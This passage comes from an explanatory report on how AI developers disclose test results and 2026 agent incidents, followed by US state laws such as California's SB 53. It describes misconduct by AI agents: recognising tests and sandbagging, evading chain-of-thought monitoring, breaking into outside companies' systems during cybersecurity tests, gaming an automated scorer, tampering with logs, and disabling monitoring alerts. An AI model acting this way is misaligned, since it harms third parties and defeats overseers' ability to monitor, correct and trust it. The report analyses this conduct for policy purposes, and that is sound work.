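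Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often such details are missing. They built a system that collects evaluation results from many sources and puts them into one format. It labels each score with the exact benchmark, the part the model took and the scoring method. For instance, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH is for the advanced part of a 500-question version. The system also flags results that are missing settings such as the prompt or the maximum answer length.

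They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail that another researcher would need to repeat the test. When they compared reports of the same kind of result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these basic fields and developers none. The collection covers AI benchmarks in general, so these figures don't directly measure the quality of dangerous-capability tests. System cards may also contain details that the data sources left out.

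Repeating a test matters because different testers often get different answers. Where several organisations in the collection had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the groups. Some of those differences will be innocent results of different settings. But only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, so readers often have no second result to check a developer's own figure against.

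Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A reporting standard can force a developer to describe properly the tests it chooses to include, but a report that leaves out a whole test may still look complete. Registering tests in advance, as drug companies must do with trials, would address that problem more directly.

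### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the published result would make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model would misbehave in a share *p* of real tasks, but it recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a rate of *p* × (1 − *r*). A measured rate of 3% would mean a real rate of 6% if the model recognises half of its tests, and 30% if it recognises nine in ten.

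The rate in Anthropic's sandbox test fell from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.1 recognised none of the scenarios as tests, recognition alone could explain the fall only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 85% of them and behaved perfectly in every one. Results from two other models suggest a real improvement. Help Net Security reports rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, although both models said less often than Mythos 5.2 that they suspected a test. However, such statements are only a rough guide, since a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

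Google faces the same difficulty with Argon. thezvi reports that the model is much more aware of being tested than earlier ones, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. In one case he quotes, Argon decided against an attack, reasoning that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper" if it went ahead. Google would want the model to decide against the attack, but the stated reason might not apply when the model does not expect researchers to be watching.

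Developers often check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. thezvi reports that Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but that the model can often evade this monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then does somewhat worse on hard tasks. If a model hid its suspicions, developers would underestimate its awareness of tests.

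Google discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the part of its Argon report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could make such discussions more useful by publishing each result separately for runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test and for the rest. If the two rates were similar, readers would have more reason to trust the overall figure. A large gap would suggest that the model may behave worse in real use, though it wouldn't show by how much.

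## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and when the public was told

AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems in 2026. The models were acting as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks with little or no human direction. In most cases, a developer or its contractor was testing how well a model could attack computers, and the model reached real systems outside the test.

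The table gives the date each developer learned what its model had done, as well as the date it told anyone, so that failing to notice a break-in is not mistaken for hiding it.

| Case | What happened | Developer learned of it | Told those affected or a government | Public heard | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems, mainly on 11–13 July | 20 July | About 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
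| OpenAI and Medicare | An agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian statistics portal on 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Models in cybersecurity tests entered their systems, from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | Gemini entered their systems during a cybersecurity test in May | By late July | Yes, but no date given | 18 September | Wall Street Journal |
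| Meta and an outside service | Muse Spark 1.1 entered its systems during a cybersecurity test, date not given | Late July | Not stated | 5 August | The Information |

Of the four developers, only Anthropic announced a case before a victim, a government or a journalist did. The next table splits each delay into the time before the developer noticed and the time after. Some figures are minimums or maximums because the companies gave only a month or part of a month instead of an exact date.

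| Case | Break-in to developer noticing | Noticing to telling those affected or a government | Noticing to public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | About 1 day | 1 day, for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic | About 12 to 16 weeks, for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google | Up to 13 weeks | Not known | At least 7 weeks |
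| Meta | Not known | Not known | Up to 2 weeks |

### Late detection

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, stopped the attack itself and published an account of it on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its data was safe, and three days later found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

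OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. They decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

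Under a law that covered only confirmed break-ins, OpenAI would have had nothing to report about Hugging Face until 20 July. A law that also covered unauthorised internet access during tests would have applied in May, when a regulator could still have asked whether the tests were safe to continue. Such a law would also have to define when a company has "obtained" information, a question that DuPont's case raised.

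Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to notice its own cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that it began reviewing old test transcripts on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's announcement. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected anything and might never have known without the review.

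The cybersecurity company Irregular had supplied the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the environments were connected to the internet when Anthropic believed they were not. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then told the other affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta learned of its case this way, its spokesman told Griffin and Metz (*Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). OpenAI had also used Irregular's tests, and on 4 August it disclosed a separate break-in linked to them (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

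Hugging Face's decision to publish therefore led to the discoveries at Anthropic and Meta, and to that of the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in a review it began after the July attack. This is good evidence for disclosure, of a kind the tobacco and opioid cases don't provide. The tobacco and opioid companies knew what they had found, and publication would have helped outsiders. In 2026, publication also helped other developers find problems in their own tests that they had not known to look for.

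A duty to publish could have done little on its own in the months before July, because Anthropic could not have reported in April what it discovered in July. A duty to review transcripts on a fixed schedule might have led to an earlier discovery.

### Late disclosure

The Medicare case combined both kinds of delay. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after the agent entered the portal on 18 June, US time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so late detection may account for nearly two-thirds of the delay, but the company then waited at least another 29 days before emailing the government.

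Australians know these dates because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the correspondence day by day. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

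Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, then announced the breach at a press conference in New York. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI replied that it had found the activity in its own review and had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that in October OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, accepted that the company should have been "a lot faster". He said the review had involved 50 petabytes of data. That may excuse some of the delay before 12 August, but not the four weeks after it.

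The government caused part of the delay in telling the public. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The officials had reason to be cautious because they were still checking the extent of the breach. But if a law required developers to tell only a government, the public would have to wait until that government chose to inform it, much as doctors depended on the FDA to learn what Purdue had reported about withdrawal symptoms.

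Google is the clearest case of a company that knew of a problem and did not tell the public. Irregular had told Google about it by late July, and Google confirmed the three break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had told the affected companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Google had also notified authorities.

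Google argued that the public did not need to know, because Gemini had stopped each time it detected that the systems were real, and the companies had suffered no harm. This is a reasonable argument about how serious the incidents were, but a weaker reason for silence, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged similar incidents, and anyone relying on public statements would have thought that Google's model had avoided the problem.

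Meta confirmed that its AI model had breached a third-party company during testing on the same day that The Information, a technology news site, reported the breach. This was at most about two weeks after Irregular's notice, and Meta might have been preparing its own announcement. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

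In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, a case not included in the table, and that OpenAI officials had known about it and decided not to disclose it. According to the Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI's reasons were that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company also acknowledged a break-in at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, only after others had made it public.

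The companies withheld these incidents from the public for weeks or months, whereas DuPont kept its blood results from the EPA for twenty years. They also told some victims before the public, which is the right order if a victim needs time to secure its systems. That reason no longer justified Google's silence once the affected companies had been able to secure theirs.

### Reports and outside investigators

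When AI companies did disclose, some gave far more detail than tobacco companies ever volunteered. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the evidence, when Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it. Its first statement left many questions open. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

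On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had given the two organisations about 1,300 transcripts, including the text the agents produced while reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, found that the models could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. The models also tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead, but the corrected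 account is more worrying for people who rely on automated tests of AI models.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July in that investigation. This excluded the warning signs of May and June, and an episode on 19 July in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The public account of both comes from OpenAI itself. The company also left out the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini points out, so readers can't judge how far the instructions encouraged what followed.

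Anthropic disclosed details that reflected badly on its models. Claude Opus 4.7 identified in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic still described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement favours the company, and outsiders could not check it without the transcripts. Anthropic was discussing a review by METR in July and was still planning one a month later. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic has since reported a fourth break-in, after a researcher resigned over safety concerns.

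OpenAI responded to the criticism by setting up its own reporting process, which *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered on 16 September. Employees report misaligned behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. If the twelve-day target had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, publication would have been due by 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

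The six cases that OpenAI published with the new process included models hiding mistakes from users and an unreleased model passing on instructions to conceal cheating. The oldest case dated from October 2025, and the public learned of it about eleven months later. OpenAI cautioned that six examples do not show how often its models misbehave. It also acknowledged that the industry had no explicit standard for such disclosures and said it hoped its process would be a first step towards one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

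A standard would have to settle how certain a developer must be before it reports an incident. In October Lehane promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately, but only once OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, and he gave no deadline. He said some governments wanted a deep analysis and others wanted to be told at once. The Hugging Face case suggests that they need both an early alert and a later analysis, because the victim could not wait five weeks for a technical report and the first account was partly wrong.

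### What American law required

American law had no general rule requiring OpenAI or its rivals to report dangerous behaviour when they discovered it. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September described the existing rules, each of which depended on some further consequence, such as a loss to investors or the exposure of personal data.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule did not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private. Google's parent company and Meta are public, but a break-in at a small outside firm would probably not be material to investors in companies of their size. The deadline also starts only when the company itself decides that the incident is material, so a company could make the kind of argument that DuPont made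 about substantial risk.

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in fields such as healthcare and finance. Those laws might have applied in one of Anthropic's cases, where Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic did not say whether the rows contained personal information. In the Medicare case, the portal belonged to a foreign government, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached personal information.

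The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about the safety of its products, such as by concealing a known weakness. Such a case depends largely on what the company has claimed, as New York's case against GlaxoSmithKline did. The Justice Department could also prosecute a company that recklessly or knowingly let its system commit a crime.

State attorneys general can demand documents after an incident. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve its files, according to Axios. Some state laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Members of Congress have proposed a federal duty to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

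None of the federal rules clearly covers alarming behaviour that stays inside a test. If the agents had failed to break into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have learned almost as much about what its models would try to do. But it might have had no legal duty to tell anyone, because there would have been no breach and no victim.

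## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of some of their safety tests. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. Developers write their own safety rules but must publish and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators dropped the most controversial parts of the earlier bill, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

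### Which companies and dangers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any fine-tuning or other training that the developer adds to an earlier model. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

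Most of the act's duties, and all of its fines, apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. They do not have to publish a safety framework or test results, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could release one of the world's most capable models without reporting any tests.

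Under SB 53, OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on how many operations went into training it. That is a more objective test than the company's opinion, but outsiders often don't know that number. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

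The act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
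- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than another AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The words "single incident" exclude harms like those from tobacco and opioids. Cigarettes and OxyContin killed people one at a time over many years, and no single incident would have met the threshold of 50. Some alleged harms from AI are similar. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*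 (2026). SB 53 would not require OpenAI to publish internal research on those harms if it had any.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights and the dangers of using models internally. It must also explain how the company reviews test results before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house.

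SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state can fine those that do not. Developers had previously been free to break such promises. The act sets no thresholds of its own and does not name any test that a developer must run.

Developers can still change those promises. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. As the act is worded, a company could find that a model exceeds one of its limits, relax the limit, release the model and explain the change up to a month later. It would still have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, and careful readers might notice the new limit there.

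A frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

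SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, or for combining with other software. This removes the excuse Google gave in 2025, that the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. In a staged release like that of Gemini 4 Carbon, the report would be due when the first outside partner received the model to use in its work, or later if that partner received it mainly to evaluate it.

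A company's internal use of a model does not count as deployment, so a developer could rely on a model for months without publishing anything about it, as long as outsiders had access only to develop or evaluate it.

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state. Like the tobacco companies' duty to preserve health documents, this retention duty helps only if an investigator later asks for the material.

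The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Under a similar rule, Purdue's staff would have struggled to defend their redrawn graphs of blood levels, while the osteoarthritis article would have raised a harder question about what its authors knew.

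### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know what they contain.

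All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
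- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Most of the 2026 break-ins would be hard to fit into this list. Nobody is known to have died or been injured when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage of $1 billion. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack counts as deception. The agents tampered with records of their actions, and although they were taking part in a cybersecurity test, it was designed to measure hacking, not deceit. Newsom evidently thought the definition needed work, because in September he asked for proposals to extend it to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging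 Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

Even with a wider definition of a critical safety incident, SB 53 would not require a developer to warn the victim. If the Medicare breach had counted as such an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, 15 days after its security team documented it and two weeks before the company wrote to the Australian government. But the report would have gone to an office in California.

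The public would not have seen that report either, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027 it must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined, so readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies were involved.

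### Whistleblowers and fines

A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them for reporting it. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee sues over a dismissal or other penalty and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

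Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously and send monthly updates to anyone who does. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director a report accuses.

These protections would have helped Victor DeNoble, whose secrecy agreement with Philip Morris kept him from talking freely about his nicotine research. An AI researcher in his position could now take the findings to the Attorney General. But the act would not protect the researcher for giving them to a journalist or, as DeNoble wanted to do, publishing them in a journal. It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of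 legal violations.

A large developer that breaks SB 53's rules on publishing, reporting or truthful statements, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue that a company needs to count as large. The laws on drug trials and toxic chemicals allow penalties to grow with each day that a company fails to report, but SB 53 refers only to violations, so it is unclear whether the penalty for a late report would increase with the delay.

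### One release, from test to publication

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue is about to release a model. The model scores above the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons in a biology test that the company's framework requires. The company adds safeguards and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. A different team finds that the model is very good at manipulating people, which the framework does not cover. Staff have already used the model internally for three months, and the company has assessed whether it might escape oversight during that use.

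| Information | Who must receive it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The safety framework | The public, apart from any redactions |
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The public |
| The biology exercise and its result | The public, but only as a summary |
| The role of outside testers and the steps taken under the framework | The public, but only as a summary |
| The assessment of internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, as a confidential summary |
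| A critical safety incident, if one occurs | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |
| The manipulation result | Nobody |
| Test transcripts, detailed scores and objections from staff | Nobody |
| Redacted passages | Nobody, but the company must keep them for five years |

The value of the published report depends on how much detail the biology summary contains. The act sets no minimum and gives no state agency a general power to specify what a summary must include. A developer might argue that it has summarized a result if it states only that the model met its launch requirements, in a statement like the one in Google's model card. In this example, such a statement could be misleading because the model met the requirements only after the company added safeguards. The Attorney General could challenge it on that ground, but would first have to find out about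 the original score.

The company can release the model however worrying the summary is, unless its own framework forbids it. If it cancelled the release because of the biology result, it would not have to publish a transparency report. Drug companies had a similar exemption for abandoned drugs until federal rules removed it. The exemption matters for AI because a company can keep using a model that it has decided is too dangerous to sell. Only the state would then receive a summary of any assessment of that internal use.

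### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Critics accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within about six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) described both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

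OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

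The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not know whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on where it set the threshold for long-range autonomy, though the earlier model's results do not prove that the new model crossed it.

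The timing of OpenAI's explanation is also a problem, because the company clarified its framework in a document published with the model, after it had decided that the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI did nothing wrong if the explanation restated what the framework had always meant, but if it changed the meaning, the company should have published a modified framework and justified the change. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

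OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. The act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading the public, but not to the separate duty to follow the framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI honestly believed its interpretation and still broke the law, although an ambiguous framework would make a violation harder to prove. Stelling and colleagues had warned of this difficulty when they found vague wording throughout the industry's frameworks.

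The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 required so little. He argued that a company could choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it did not break the plan or lie about it.

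The dispute does show one benefit of publication. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating, so outsiders could compare the two without a leak or a lawsuit. Nobody could check Philip Morris's promises this way until the company's files became public decades later.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and filed the lawsuit on 16 November. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models did not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing.

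Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

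This charge is more specific than Amodei's claim that the industry had lied, because a court can check both numbers. If they are right, OpenAI withheld about two-thirds of the incidents from the public. The numbers don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and the true total is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

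OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour since the attack. OpenAI's technical report and its cooperation with outside investigators support that claim for the Hugging Face case, but they don't address the allegation about the other incidents.

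The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which concerns harm to rights that a community shares. Xinhua, the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press and CBS News do not mention SB 53 among the grounds. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could cite a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. But much of Bonta's case seems to depend on a conflict between OpenAI's promises and its actions.

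The older law gives the state some remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation.

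The Associated Press also reports that Bonta referred to an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Of the behaviour that developers disclosed in 2026, this comes closest to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It would qualify if the agents had used deception and the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports of such incidents to the state are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

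### "Trust but verify"

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published an assessment of how California should implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) describes the problem the law addresses as an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their reasons, and on government bodies to check their claims.

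Under the act, California must rely on companies' own accounts unless a complaint, a whistleblower or an investigation gives it a reason to look further. The Office of Emergency Services can read incident reports and summaries, and the Attorney General can sue, but neither has a routine right under the act to test a model or inspect a developer's records. In OpenAI's case, the allegation about 80 incidents emerged from an investigation, not from the published documents.

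Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step but say that California must get better at evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say the state still has to make several basic choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

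Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in those choices. One author now works for Anthropic, another works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves, which the report discloses, are a reason to read its recommendations carefully, though the same people also know unusually well how the companies and the state work.

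### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that the act covers only large frontier developers, and only models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Smaller frontier developers have a few duties under California's law but none under New York's.

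New York's act differs from California's mainly in speed and enforcement. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would give officials a chance to respond during an attack, but the developer would know less about what had happened when reporting it.

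Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year from 2028. No other American jurisdiction requires such audits, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). An auditor who had examined OpenAI's practices before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex might have questioned the company's reading of its framework in time for it to add the safeguards.

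Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws intentionally, and all three have survived federal attempts to discourage state regulation of AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, groups them as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. California's act only partly supports the second claim, since developers can revise their own frameworks. The grouping also understates how much Illinois has changed the approach, since an audit requires someone outside the company to examine its work.

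California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

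The other law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, that developers can choose to hire. An audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. This gives careful companies a reason to be audited, but a company that expects a bad report can still avoid it.

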